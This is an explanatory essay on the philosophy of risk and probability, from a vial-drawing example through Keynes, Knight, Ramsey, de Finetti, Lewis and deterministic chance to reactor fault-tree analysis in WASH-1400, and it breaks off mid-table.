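# Whether risk is a feature of the world or of our knowledge

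## What it means to ask whether a risk is real

In everyday speech, a risk is the possibility that something unwanted will happen. People often put a number on it, such as a 1% risk of dying in an operation. Philosophers, statisticians and engineers have disagreed for about a century about what such a number describes. It could describe the world, as a weight or a temperature does, or how confident the speaker is, or how far the evidence points towards a bad outcome. People call something a risk only when they would mind it happening, so some of the word's meaning may also come from their values. Realism about risk is the view that at least some risks exist, and are as large as they are, independently of what anyone thinks.

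Suppose a hospital tray holds 100 vials. One is contaminated and will kill the patient who receives it; the other 99 are harmless. They all look the same to the nurse, who draws one at random and will inject it. A technician watching through a window has already marked the contaminated vial, but only he knows what the mark means.

Before the draw, the chance that the patient dies is 1 in 100, and the nurse and the technician agree on that figure. The technician knows which vial is bad but not which one the nurse will pick, so his extra knowledge does not help him yet. Once she has picked, the vial in her hand is either safe or deadly. The technician sees whether it carries his mark, so he is certain one way or the other, while the nurse has learned nothing and still believes to degree 0.01 that she is holding the bad one. The patient, whom nobody has told about the contamination, would say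 there is no risk.

Even before the nurse came in, one vial was bad and the other 99 were good. Only the draw was still undecided, so the 1 in 100 risk was a property of the draw and never of any vial.

### Three kinds of probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts of probability, and the answer to "what is the risk now?" depends on which one is meant.

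Objective chance is a probability that is a feature of the world, whatever anyone believes or knows. The standard example is radioactive decay. A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, and this would be true even if nobody knew that radium existed.

Credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, from 0 to 1. One traditional way to measure it is by the bets the person regards as fair. If the nurse's credence that her vial is the bad one is 0.01, she should regard one penny as a fair price for a ticket that pays a pound if it is.

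Evidential probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a statement, whether or not anyone believes it to that degree. Suppose the nurse had a bad scare last week and now feels that the odds of the vial being bad are even. Her credence is 0.5, but her evidence (100 vials, one bad, a random draw) still supports 0.01. That figure changes with the evidence, so it is not a fact about the vial alone. If we add what the technician knows about the mark, it becomes 0 or 1. Some philosophers doubt that evidential probabilities exist in addition to the credences of sensible people.

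Before the draw, all three figures are 0.01. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), held that chance changes with time. He imagined someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% after some bad turns and 78% at 11:45. When the walker reaches the centre at 11:49, it becomes 100% and stays there. By Lewis's reasoning, once the nurse has drawn a vial, the chance that it is the bad one is 0 or 1. Her credence is still 0.01, so it no longer matches the chance, but she has made no mistake because she has no evidence about which vial she drew.

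Carl Hoefer disagrees, because he holds that chances do not depend on time. Eagle (2012) sets out Hoefer's view in *Is the Past a Matter of Chance?* but sides with Lewis about the actual world. On Hoefer's account, the chance attached to that draw remains 1 in 100 permanently, and the technician has evidence that overrides it. The two accounts agree about what the nurse should believe and what the technician should believe, so we cannot decide between them by looking at how either person ought to behave.

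The 1 in 100 chance before the draw is also open to doubt. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* notes that Lewis took chance to be incompatible with determinism. If the state of the nurse's brain and muscles fixed in advance which vial she would take, then on his view the chance was already 0 or 1 before she picked, and the 0.01 was only a credence or an evidential probability. Lewis thought that a coin toss does involve real chance, partly because air resistance depends on the chance making and breaking of chemical bonds, and he offered radioactive decay as an example for readers who doubted this. We can repair the vial example the same way, by having a machine driven by radioactive decay make the pick.

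### Five senses of "risk"

So far "risk" has meant a probability, but the word has other uses. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson lists the five most common technical uses of the word and illustrates each with an example about smoking.

| Sense of "risk" | Example from smoking | Example from the tray |
|---|---|---|
| An unwanted event that may or may not occur | Lung cancer is a major risk for smokers | The patient's death |
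| The cause of such an event | Smoking is the biggest health risk in industrialised countries | The contaminated vial |
| The probability of such an event | The risk that smoking shortens a smoker's life is as high as 50% | 1 in 100 |
| The expected value of such an event (its probability times its severity) | The total risk from smoking exceeds that from any other cause that risk analysts have examined | 0.01 deaths |
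| The fact that someone decides under known probabilities | Whether to smoke is a "decision under risk", because the probabilities of the diseases are so well known | The nurse decides whether to draw, knowing the odds |

Suppose the nurse has drawn a harmless vial. Is the risk still there? If "risk" means the cause, it is still on the tray, as deadly as before, and it threatens the next patient whether or not anyone knows about it. If "risk" means a decision under known probabilities, it cannot exist without a decision-maker who knows something, so a realist would have no reason to claim it as a feature of the world. If it means a probability, the answer depends on which of the three kinds of probability is meant.

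Ordinary usage tends to treat risk as a feature of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a person who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain, but she runs no risk of poisoning because the species has no poison. The entry compares the relation between risk and uncertainty to that between truth and belief. Similarly, once a nurse has a harmless vial in her hand, her patient seems to run no risk from it. But most people would also say that the patient ran a risk when the nurse reached for the tray, even after he had come through unharmed. Both judgements are natural, but they concern different moments, and deciding whether that difference is enough to reconcile them requires some theory of chance.

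The tray is artificial in that its probabilities are fully known, which matters for the fifth sense. Hansson points out that, strictly speaking, this happens only in idealised textbook cases, such as dice and coins known to be fair. A real nurse has to trust whoever counted the bad vials. Hansson adds that for people who are not experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the dominant part of the risk. Suppose the nurse gives 95% credence to the official count and 5% to the possibility that the whole batch is bad. Her credence that she is about to draw a deadly vial is then (0.95 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 1) = 0.0595, which is nearly six times the official figure, even if the official count is correct. About five sixths of that credence comes from her doubt about the count.

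### Expected harm

The fourth sense is the standard one in professional risk analysis. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by a measure of its severity:

expected harm = probability × severity

If severity means the number of deaths, the expected harm of the nurse's draw is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 deaths. Once she has drawn, the same calculation based on what the technician knows gives either 0 deaths or 1. The units of expected harm depend on the units of probability and severity. Engineers usually state probability per year and damage in money, so the result is in euros per year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains.

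The risk from the same tray also depends on how we measure severity. If we count days of life lost instead of deaths, a patient with 10,000 days left (about 27 years) faces an expected loss of 100 days, while one with 500 days left faces an expected loss of 5. If we count deaths, the two patients face the same risk. The contamination and the odds are the same in both calculations.

Multiplying probability by consequence also hides how likely and how large the harm is. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* quotes a 1985 calculation for a reactor meltdown that would kill 50,000 people and has a probability of 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year. The expected harm is 0.0005 deaths per reactor-year, a twentieth of the figure for one draw from the tray. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, found "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare catastrophe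 with a frequent small loss. They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence, kept separate.

The product is sometimes useful. If 100 nurses use the whole tray on 100 patients, exactly one patient dies, and 100 × 0.01 gives the right total. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) allows that expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for individual risk, but not otherwise, and denies that this or any other measure is the risk itself.

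### Which part of a risk depends on us

The calculation rests on the three components of a risk: the possible event, its probability, and what makes the event bad. One can ask whether each depends on us, but "depends" can mean two things. If the technician bangs on the window, the nurse will put the vial down and the danger will pass. His belief has then changed the world by leading him to act, which is compatible with realism. A risk whose size differed merely because someone thought differently, with everything else in the room unchanged, would refute realism.

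The unwanted event is the easiest part of a risk to be a realist about. If everyone in the hospital came to believe that all the vials were safe, the contaminated one would still kill. Some unwanted events are exceptions because they consist partly in what people think. Nobody can fall into disgrace, for example, unless others think badly of him.

People disagree about whether probability is real. The statistician David Spiegelhalter thinks that events are real but that their probabilities generally are not. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, a reprint of an essay from 2024, he describes flipping a coin, peeking at it, covering it and asking someone for "your" probability of heads. People grudgingly repeat "50–50", although no randomness is left, only their ignorance. He is a realist about rain, because either it rains or it does not, and anyone can measure how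 much. But a forecast of a 70% probability of rain has no true value to compare it with. He makes exceptions for the subatomic world and, more guardedly, for lotteries, dice and shuffled cards, where it might be reasonable to speak of "the" probability. A random draw from a tray arguably belongs with these, but a forecast for a unique event, such as his own chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, does not.

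Spiegelhalter argues partly that every probability rests on judgements and doubtful assumptions. After an audience has given 50–50 odds on a coin flip, he sometimes shows them that the coin has two heads, so even their initial odds rested on trust in him. *Why probability probably doesn't exist (but it is useful to act like it does)*, a 2025 post on a statistics blog, replies that the same is true of almost any area of mathematics. This seems right, since a measured length also rests on assumptions and few people conclude that lengths are unreal. But it doesn't answer his other argument, which is that there is no "probability-ometer", whereas lengths can be measured with a ruler.

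Calling an outcome bad involves values, and the Society for Risk Analysis glossary includes them in its definition of risk, which refers to consequences for "something that humans value". Hansson explains how risk analysts nevertheless arrive at figures they call objective. They combine objectivist probabilities, interpreted as frequencies or physical tendencies and not merely as degrees of belief, with objectivist utilities, which measure how good or bad an outcome is by some objective quantity, such as the number of deaths. Anyone can check that number, but being able to check it doesn't establish that deaths are the right thing to count. If we counted days of life lost instead, the deaths of the two patients with 10,000 and 500 days left would receive very different weights.

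Because these are separate questions, a person can answer yes to one and no to another without contradiction. A physicist and a moral philosopher who agree that the contaminated vial kills may still give opposite answers. The physicist may hold that the chance of radioactive decay is as real as the atom's mass, but that nothing is bad unless somebody minds it. The philosopher may hold that probabilities are only degrees of belief, but that agony is bad whatever anyone thinks of it.

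Expected harm depends on whatever its factors, probability and severity, depend on. The nurse and the technician reach different figures after the draw even though they agree about the poison and about how bad death is. Two hospital managers who agree about the odds can still differ because one counts deaths and the other counts days. Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, describes a literature divided between those who say that risk analysis measures objective risk and those who say that there are only subjective descriptions. Either side can find support in the same number by looking at a different factor. Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, rejects both positions and holds that risk has both objective and subjective components.

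## Chance in the world and degrees of belief, 1921 to the present

### Probability as a relation to evidence

Much of the modern argument about what a probability describes goes back to two books that economists brought out in 1921. In one of them John Maynard Keynes held that probability is a relation between a body of evidence and a conclusion. Keynes (1921), in *The Meaning of Probability*, the opening chapter of his *Treatise on Probability*, compared it with distance. No place is distant in itself. It is three miles from somewhere, and we leave out the starting point when everybody knows it. In the same way, "the bridge will probably hold" is short for "the bridge will probably hold, given what the inspectors found". If knowing the evidence h would justify a rational belief of degree α in the conclusion a, Keynes wrote

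a/h = α

Keynes gave the classic account of evidential probability. It has a subjective side, because different people have different evidence. But Keynes denied that thinking a statement probable makes it so. The evidence determines the probability, and a person can misjudge it.

New evidence does not change how probable a conclusion is relative to the old evidence. Suppose a diver finds a crack in one of the piers. The bridge will probably fall relative to the evidence that now includes the crack, but it will still probably hold relative to the earlier evidence, just as a traveller's starting point is still three miles from his destination after he arrives. On this view the inspectors made no mistake, and a figure for the risk of collapse is incomplete until we say which evidence it is relative to.

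Keynes did not think that every such relation has a number. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London would quote a rate for almost anything, which seemed to contradict him. He replied with the case of the *Waratah*, a ship that had disappeared in South African waters. The rate for reinsuring her rose as time passed, fell when search ships set out, rose again when some nameless wreckage turned up, and fell when people remembered that a vessel had once drifted for two months in similar circumstances. Keynes doubted that reason alone could have produced the daily figures, such as 75%, 83% and 78%. An underwriter needs a premium that exceeds the probable loss, but doesn't need to know by how much.

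The American economist Frank Knight (1921) drew a similar distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. He reserved "risk" for uncertainty that we can measure, where we know what proportion of a group of similar cases turns out each way. We can learn that proportion by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases where we don't know the proportion, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group.

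Knight needed the distinction to explain profit. Thompson and Dean (1996), in *Competing Conceptions of Risk*, quote his argument that nobody could earn a reward for bearing a known chance, because anyone could insure it away for a small fixed cost. Profit must therefore come from bearing something that insurers cannot price. Later economists used the word "risk" more widely. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage applied it to any choice in which each option gives every possible outcome a probability. They did not mention a group of similar cases. Thompson and Dean trace the habit of treating risk as a class of decisions, the last of Hansson's five senses, to this line of work.

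Knight accepted that people form opinions about how likely a unique event is. He expected them to express these opinions as "a successes in b trials" and to feel about them as they would about any other odds. He thought that for someone facing a single isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. He also noticed that a person can estimate an objective probability and doubt the estimate at the same time. A unique case has no group of similar cases against which to check the opinion, which leaves open what the opinion is about.

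### Beliefs as betting rates

Keynes had held that a probability relation connects any two self-consistent statements. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey thought that these relations did not exist. Reviewing the *Treatise* while still a student, Ramsey (1922) gave the example of "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general". Giving such pairs a probability of 1/2 leads to contradictions, so Keynes had to say that the relation exists but has no numerical value.

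Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, reported that he could not perceive any such relations and suspected that nobody else could. Everyone agrees that a coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but nobody can say exactly what evidence this figure is relative to. The relation should be easiest to see between simple statements such as "This is red" and "That is blue", but even there nobody claims to be sure what it is. He compared this to everyone knowing the laws of geometry but being unable to tell whether any given object was round or square. He could estimate how probable one statement made another only by imagining that he knew just the first and guessing how confident he would then be in the second.

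Ramsey set out to measure the strength of a belief by what the believer would do in suitable circumstances. He rejected strength of feeling as a measure because we feel almost nothing about the things we take most firmly for granted. He treated a belief as a disposition to act, which can exist even if it is never triggered, just as a lump of arsenic is poisonous even if nobody ever eats it, because it would kill anyone who did.

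One of his examples is a traveller at a crossroads who sets off along the road he thinks is right. Across the fields he sees someone who could tell him the way. Suppose that reaching the right place is worth 10 units to him, that reaching the wrong one is worth nothing, and that the longest detour he would accept in order to ask costs him 2 units. Ramsey's formula gives his degree of belief that he is on the right road as

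p = 1 − (cost of the detour) / (value of the right place − value of the wrong place) = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8

A walker whose credence is 0.8 expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 units if he keeps walking and is sure of 10 − 2 = 8 if he makes a detour to ask. He has no reason to prefer either, so the longest detour he would accept reveals his credence.

Bets for money are a cruder measure of credence. Ramsey knew their faults: an extra pound matters less to a rich person, some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may itself change someone's mind. The price a person will pay for a bet can also reflect his values as well as his belief. A householder whose credence in a flood is 0.01 might pay more than a penny for a ticket that pays a pound after a flood, because he will need the pound more then. Ramsey's full theory avoids money and uses the values a person puts on whole courses of events.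 If someone is indifferent between a world worth v for certain and a gamble that gives a world worth w if p is true and one worth u if it is false, her credence in p is (v − u)/(w − u). Because w is the value of a whole world in which p is true, it already includes any flood damage.

Ramsey then showed that credences measured in this way must obey the rules of probability to be consistent. One of these rules is that when two events cannot both happen, the probability that either will happen is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a factory manager breaks this rule. His credence is 0.02 that a fire will be the first thing to close the factory this year, and 0.03 that a flood will be. But when someone asks about "fire or flood", the phrase alarms him, and he says 0.10. He trades tickets that pay £100 if the event they name happens, at the prices his credences make fair. A bookmaker buys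 a fire ticket from him for £2 and a flood ticket for £3, and sells him a "fire or flood" ticket for £10.

| | Fire comes first | Flood comes first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices received and paid | −£5 | −£5 | −£5 |
| "Fire or flood" ticket he holds | +£100 | +£100 | £0 |
| Fire ticket he sold | −£100 | £0 | £0 |
| Flood ticket he sold | £0 | −£100 | £0 |
| Manager's total | −£5 | −£5 | −£5 |

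The manager loses £5 whatever happens. Later writers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If his credence in "fire or flood" were below 0.05 instead of above it, the bookmaker would reverse all three trades and still win, so only a credence of exactly 0.05 protects the manager.

A manager could refuse to bet and keep his £5, but he would still value the same thing at £10 as a single ticket and £5 as two. Ramsey objected that such a person's choice would depend on how the options were offered to him. He saw the rules of probability as an extension of ordinary logic from full beliefs to partial ones. But logic does not determine which premises we start from. Ramsey wrote that a man about to draw a ball from an urn may begin with any expectations he likes, provided that they are consistent. A bookmaker therefore cannot guarantee a profit from a manager with a credence of 0.9 in fire, 0 in flood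 and 0.9 in "fire or flood", even if those credences are foolish.

Ramsey thought that we need a further, "human" logic to criticise such a person. He also warned that his conclusions did not settle what "probability" means in physics, and he never wrote the chapter he had planned on probability in science. Credence in his sense is therefore compatible with objective chance, and the betting argument alone is not enough to show that chance does not exist.

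### The unknown true probability

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti denied that objective probability exists. He reached the betting account independently of Ramsey. According to *The subjective theory*, de Finetti had a complete exposition by April 1928 and published first, in 1930, while Ramsey's paper came out posthumously in 1931. In the preface to the 1974 edition of his *Theory of Probability*, reproduced in part in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, de Finetti wrote in capitals, "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST." He compared the belief in objective probability with beliefs in the cosmic ether and in fairies and witches.

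Readers have often taken Bruno de Finetti's claim that probability does not exist as a rejection of probability altogether. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, replies that de Finetti rejected only the idea that probability is an objective property of the world. For de Finetti, probabilities do exist, as people's degrees of belief. Costa complains that David Spiegelhalter's "as if" phrasing has revived the confusion.

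For de Finetti it made no difference whether the world is deterministic. The 2,001st to 3,000th decimal digits of π are all fixed, and you could work them out with enough effort. If you haven't, one in ten is still a sensible credence that a given digit is a 5. The statistician Harold Jeffreys, who also took probability to depend on evidence, disagreed about a similar case. He wrote that the rules of mathematics either entail that the 10,000th digit of e is a 5 or contradict it, so the probability is 1 or 0. Writing for Bayesian Spectacles, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers asks why we must take all of mathematics into account for the digit but need not take all of physics into account for a coin toss. This seems a fair question for anyone who distinguishes evidential probability from a person's credence.

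A harder problem for de Finetti was that scientists and engineers constantly talk about unknown probabilities and seem to discover them. An engineer tests a stand-by pump hundreds of times to learn its true probability of failing to start. If no such probability exists, it is hard to see what she is learning.

His answer rests on a property called exchangeability. A series of tests is exchangeable for a person if her credence in any pattern of failures and successes depends only on how many failures it contains, and not on their order. For three tests, she gives "fail, start, start" the same credence as "start, start, fail". She may still let one failure make her more pessimistic about the next test. De Finetti proved that if she regards a series that could go on without end as exchangeable, her credence in any particular pattern of n tests with k failures must fit the formula

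P(pattern) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ)

θ stands for a possible long-run proportion of failures, between 0 and 1, and F describes how she spreads her credence over those proportions. θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of the pattern for someone who is sure that each test fails independently with probability θ. The integral averages this probability over all values of θ, weighted by her credence in each. So she reasons exactly as if the pump had a fixed but unknown probability of failure, although the theorem assumes only that the order of the results makes no difference to her credence.

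To see how the learning works, suppose she has a credence of 0.5 that the long-run failure rate is 10% and a credence of 0.5 that it is 50%.

- Her credence that the first test fails is (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30.
- Her credence that the first two both fail is (0.5 × 0.1²) + (0.5 × 0.5²) = 0.13.
- After seeing one failure, her credence that the next test fails is 0.13 / 0.30, or about 0.43.

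One failure has moved her from 0.30 to 0.43. As results accumulate, her credence concentrates around the proportion she has observed. A colleague who started with a different F will end up close to her, provided neither of them initially ruled out that proportion. In de Finetti's terms, they have come to agree about a proportion, which is an ordinary fact about a long series of tests, though they will naturally say they have discovered the pump's true failure probability. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, credits exchangeability with filling the gap between frequencies and degrees of belief, and thinks subjectivism could not have become a full interpretation of probability without it.

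The theorem requires a series that can be extended without limit. If a bag holds one marked and one unmarked ball and someone draws both, the two possible orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But drawing two marked balls or two unmarked ones is impossible, and no spread of credence over θ gives both outcomes zero probability. The formula holds approximately for a short stretch of a very long series, which is enough for most engineering.

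It is no help with an event that can happen only once, such as human extinction. With a single trial, the formula shrinks to

P(event) = ∫₀¹ θ dF(θ)

which is just the average of θ. Suppose two people both give the event a credence of 0.1. One is sure that θ is 0.1. The other gives a credence of 0.1 to θ being 1 and 0.9 to its being 0. If they were testing pumps, a single failure would drive them apart: the first would still expect the next test to fail with probability 0.1, and the second would be certain of it. With an event that has no second trial, they can never find out that they disagree. There is no long-run proportion for θ to refer to, and no stream of results that would bring different people to the same figure. De Finetti can therefore make sense of an argument about the true failure rate of a pump, but not of an argument about the true probability of extinction, unless it is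 an argument about what to believe.

One could try to create a series by grouping the event with others. Humans are a species, and palaeontologists know how often species have died out. But we are also mammals, primates and the only species to have built cities. Each of these is a possible reference class, a set of past cases whose frequency is used to estimate a probability, and each would give a different result or none at all. Ramsey had already pointed out that the choice of class is somewhat arbitrary and that the frequency varies considerably with it. For de Finetti, the choice is one more personal judgement, about which cases to regard as exchangeable with this one.

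Critics have found this too permissive. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* describes the charge that it allows beliefs we would normally call crazy, and quotes the statistician R. A. Fisher's complaint that probabilities of this kind measure "merely psychological tendencies" and are useless for science. The charge is much stronger where there are no results than where there are plenty, because plentiful data overwhelm most eccentric starting points. De Finetti accepted the consequences of his view. In his essay *Probabilism*, he treated even the laws of nature as statements about what we expect with practical certainty, and held that this leaves them just as useful for forecasting.

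### Chances for single cases

Frequency theorists, who define a probability as the proportion of cases in a long series, also deny that a single event has an objective probability. The philosopher Karl Popper came to disagree with them in the 1950s, partly because quantum physics seems to give probabilities for single particles. He imagined a long series of throws with a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. The fair throws barely change the proportion of sixes in the series, yet the probability of a six on any one of them is surely a sixth. Popper concluded that the probability comes from the physical set-up that produces the throw. He called it a propensity, meaning a disposition of the whole set-up to produce certain results with certain frequencies if repeated.

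A realist about risk has good reason to favor propensities. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and a level crossing can be dangerous throughout a year when nobody gets hurt. If the danger is a propensity of the crossing, it exists whether or not anyone notices it.

But the old difficulty about classes also applies to set-ups. A driver approaching the crossing is 40 years old, sober, tired, and on a wet road at night. Each fuller description gives a different arrangement, with a different frequency of accidents. We need a reason to stop at any one description. If we include everything, down to the last molecule, nobody could repeat the arrangement, so we could not learn the propensity from a frequency.

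Paul Humphreys raised another problem for the propensity theory in the 1980s. The rules of probability let us reverse conditional probabilities. From the rate at which frayed cables start fires, and a few other figures, we can calculate the probability that the cable was frayed, given that there has been a fire. But the fire has no propensity to have frayed the cable the week before, so at least some probabilities that look objective are not propensities.

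David Lewis approached the matter from the believer's side. Whatever chance is, he thought, it does not deserve the name unless knowing about it tells us what to believe. The rule that expresses this is his Principal Principle, from *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*:

C(A | chₜ(A) = x and E) = x

C stands for a reasonable person's credences before they have any evidence, and chₜ(A) is the chance of A at time t. The vertical bar means "given that". In words, if you are certain that the chance of A is x, and your other evidence E is admissible, your credence in A should be x.

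Evidence is admissible, roughly, if it bears on whether A happens only by bearing on the chance of A. Suppose you are certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads on its next toss, and then learn that it landed heads on 86 of its last 100 tosses. Your credence in heads should stay at 50%, because the record would ordinarily raise it only by being evidence about the chance, and you are already certain of that. But if a reliable time traveller tells you she has seen the next toss land heads, you should believe her and ignore the chance. Lewis counted facts about the past as admissible, along with information about how chances depend on the past.

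This explains why the chance of reaching the centre of Lewis's labyrinth had to change as the walker moved through it. Once the walker has taken a bad turn, that turn is part of the past and so has become admissible, and a walker who relied on a chance that left it out would be misled. In general, the new chance is the old chance conditional on what has happened since. If we read a risk as a chance, we therefore have to specify a time, just as we have to specify a body of evidence for an evidential probability.

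Usually we do not know the chance, and under the Principle we should then average over the possibilities. An engineer who has a credence of 0.5 that the pump's chance of failing is 0.1, and a credence of 0.5 that it is 0.5, should have a credence of 0.30 that the pump will fail, the same figure as in de Finetti's calculation. But de Finetti's θ was a proportion in a long series, whereas Lewis's x is a fact about this pump on this occasion. Lewis can therefore speak of the unknown chance of an event that will happen only once.

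Under the Principal Principle, we should match our credence in an event to its chance, but we have no way of finding that chance without a theory or a series of similar cases. A particular radium atom can decay only once, but physicists know its chance of decaying this year because they have observed enormous numbers of other radium atoms and have a theory that covers them all. Knight wrote that it does not matter how unique an event is if we can calculate a real probability for it, but he added that we can rarely do this in business.

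### If the past and the laws fix everything

A world is deterministic if its complete state at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. The Principal Principle seems to rule out any chance between 0 and 1 in such a world. Let H be the whole history of the world up to now and L the laws, and suppose they together entail that a certain ship will sink. Anyone who takes H and L as given must be certain that it will sink. But H and L are admissible, so by the Principle that person's credence must also equal the chance, which is therefore 1. If H and L entail that the ship will stay afloat, the same reasoning makes the chance 0.

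If risks are chances and the world is deterministic, every risk is 0 or 1. A ship that sinks was then certain to sink before it left port, and one that comes home safely was never at risk during its voyage, so it cannot have had a lucky escape.

Physics has not settled whether our world is deterministic. In the usual understanding of quantum mechanics it is not, but some rival interpretations, such as David Bohm's, are deterministic and make the same experimental predictions. So a realist who believes in risks between 0 and 1 must either assume that the world is not deterministic or explain how a deterministic world could contain real chances.

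The simplest answer is to give up chance and treat every risk as a credence or an evidential probability. De Finetti would have seen no loss in this. In *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, Patrick Suppes discusses de Finetti's rejection of both determinism and indeterminism. That rejection fits de Finetti's remark that whether an event is actually determined does not matter to a forecaster.

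The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had already seen why probability might not be only a measure of ignorance. The manager of a life insurance company does not know when any of his customers will die, yet his calculations are good enough for the company to pay its shareholders a dividend every year. Such reliable results would be strange if probability measured only his ignorance. Poincaré drew attention to processes in which a tiny difference at the start makes a large difference at the end. For example, on a wheel with many narrow red and black sectors, a slightly harder push can move the pointer from red to black. Almost any smooth spread of credence over the speed of the push will put about half the credence on speeds that lead to red. The figure of one half depends mainly on how the wheel is built and hardly at all on the person watching it.

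Keynes discussed Poincaré's examples in the *Treatise* and looked for a middle position. He suggested that an event is due to objective chance if even wide knowledge of the laws and stable facts, plus a few particular facts, would not help anyone predict it. This definition depends on hypothetical knowledge rather than on what any actual person knows, and Keynes concluded that so-called objective chance is a special case of the subjective kind.

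More recent defenders of chance want an account that depends less on knowledge. Barry Loewer, in *Determinism and Chance* (2001), built on Lewis's idea that the laws of nature are whatever appears in the summary of the world's events that best combines simplicity with information. If that summary contains probabilities, these are the chances. Loewer argued that the best summary could contain probabilities even in a deterministic world. The laws of motion allow an ice cube in warm water to grow if the molecules start in one of a few very peculiar arrangements. Physicists explain why ice melts by adding that the universe began in a highly ordered state and that a particular uniform probability distribution applies to the exact arrangements compatible with that state. These additions make the summary only slightly more complex but far more informative about ice, gases and engines. The chance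 that the cube melts, given its temperature and surroundings, is then just under 1, even though the exact arrangement of molecules already determines whether it melts.

Someone who takes this view can keep the Principal Principle only by treating the exact arrangement as inadmissible, like the time traveller's report. Jonathan Schaffer, in *Deterministic Chance?* (2007), objected that a number which needs this protection does not function as a chance. He listed several other requirements for chances besides guiding belief. If an event has some chance of happening now, it should be possible for it to happen given the actual past and laws, but in a deterministic world only what actually happens meets this requirement. Chances should also be about the future, whereas the probabilities in Loewer's account come from a distribution over how the universe began. Schaffer concluded that a deterministic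 world contains only chances of 0 and 1, and that the other useful probabilities there are epistemic, meaning that they concern what we know.

Luke Glynn defended the opposite conclusion in *Deterministic Chance* (2010). Sciences such as genetics have their own probabilistic laws. If both parents carry one copy of the gene for a recessive disease, each child has a 1/4 chance of inheriting the disease, and this would be a law of genetics even if the motion of every molecule were fixed in advance. Glynn proposed that chances are relative to a level of description as well as to a time. The child's chance is 0 or 1 relative to fundamental physics and 1/4 relative to genetics. These figures are compatible, just as a passenger can have one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground. Glynn's proposal requires applying Schaffer's test about possibility one level at a time. At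 the level of genetics, the child inherits the disease in one possible world with the same genetic laws and the same history, as a geneticist would describe it, and does not inherit it in another.

Whether this rescues realism about risk depends on what we think of levels. A follower of Schaffer can say that we use genetics only because we cannot track the molecules, so the 1/4 still reflects our ignorance. Glynn's defenders can answer that the ratio of sick to healthy children was there before anyone studied it and would remain if someone did track the molecules. This second argument seems stronger for inherited disease than for many other risks, because it needs a science with probabilistic laws that cover the event. Genetics and the physics of gases have such laws, but nobody has found any for the collapse of civilisations or human extinction. If the world is deterministic, a defender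 of Glynn's view who claims that such an event has a real chance between 0 and 1 still has to say which laws give it that chance.

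## Reactor safety and risk relative to an observer, 1975 to 1990

In the early 1970s American officials wanted a probability for the melting of a reactor's core, an event that had never happened in a commercial reactor and had no probabilistic law of its own. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so if the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and radioactive material may escape. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power, and its officials hoped to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, according to a later history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For a long time they had no good way to show this. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission had polled experts about an accident that might kill 3,400 people, and put its probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The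 Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the commission admitted nobody knew or ever would know the exact figure.

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began a three-year study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400. By then American reactors of the relevant kind had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a core melting. This record proved little about how often cores melt, because even if they melted once per 100 reactor-years on average, the probability of no melts in 200 would be about 13%. Rasmussen's team therefore had to work out the probability of a melt from the smaller failures that would lead to it.

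### Calculating the probability of an accident that has not happened

The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches forwards wherever a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree starts from a system failure and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The analyst continues until she reaches parts, such as pumps and valves, that have failed often enough elsewhere for her to know their failure rates.

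Rasmussen's team illustrated the fault tree with the electricity supply to a reactor's safety systems. These systems need alternating current to run and direct current for the controls that switch it on, so losing either one disables them. If each has a probability of 0.001 of failing, the probability of losing power is very nearly the sum, 0.002. The alternating current can come from the outside grid or from diesel generators on the site, so it fails only if both fail. If the grid fails with probability 0.02, the diesels fail with probability 0.05, and the two failures are independent, the probability of both is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

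The 0.002 then goes into an event tree. Suppose that a large pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails with probability 0.01 even when it has power.

| After the pipe bursts | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling both work | 0.001 × 0.998 × 0.99 | 0.000988 | Survives |
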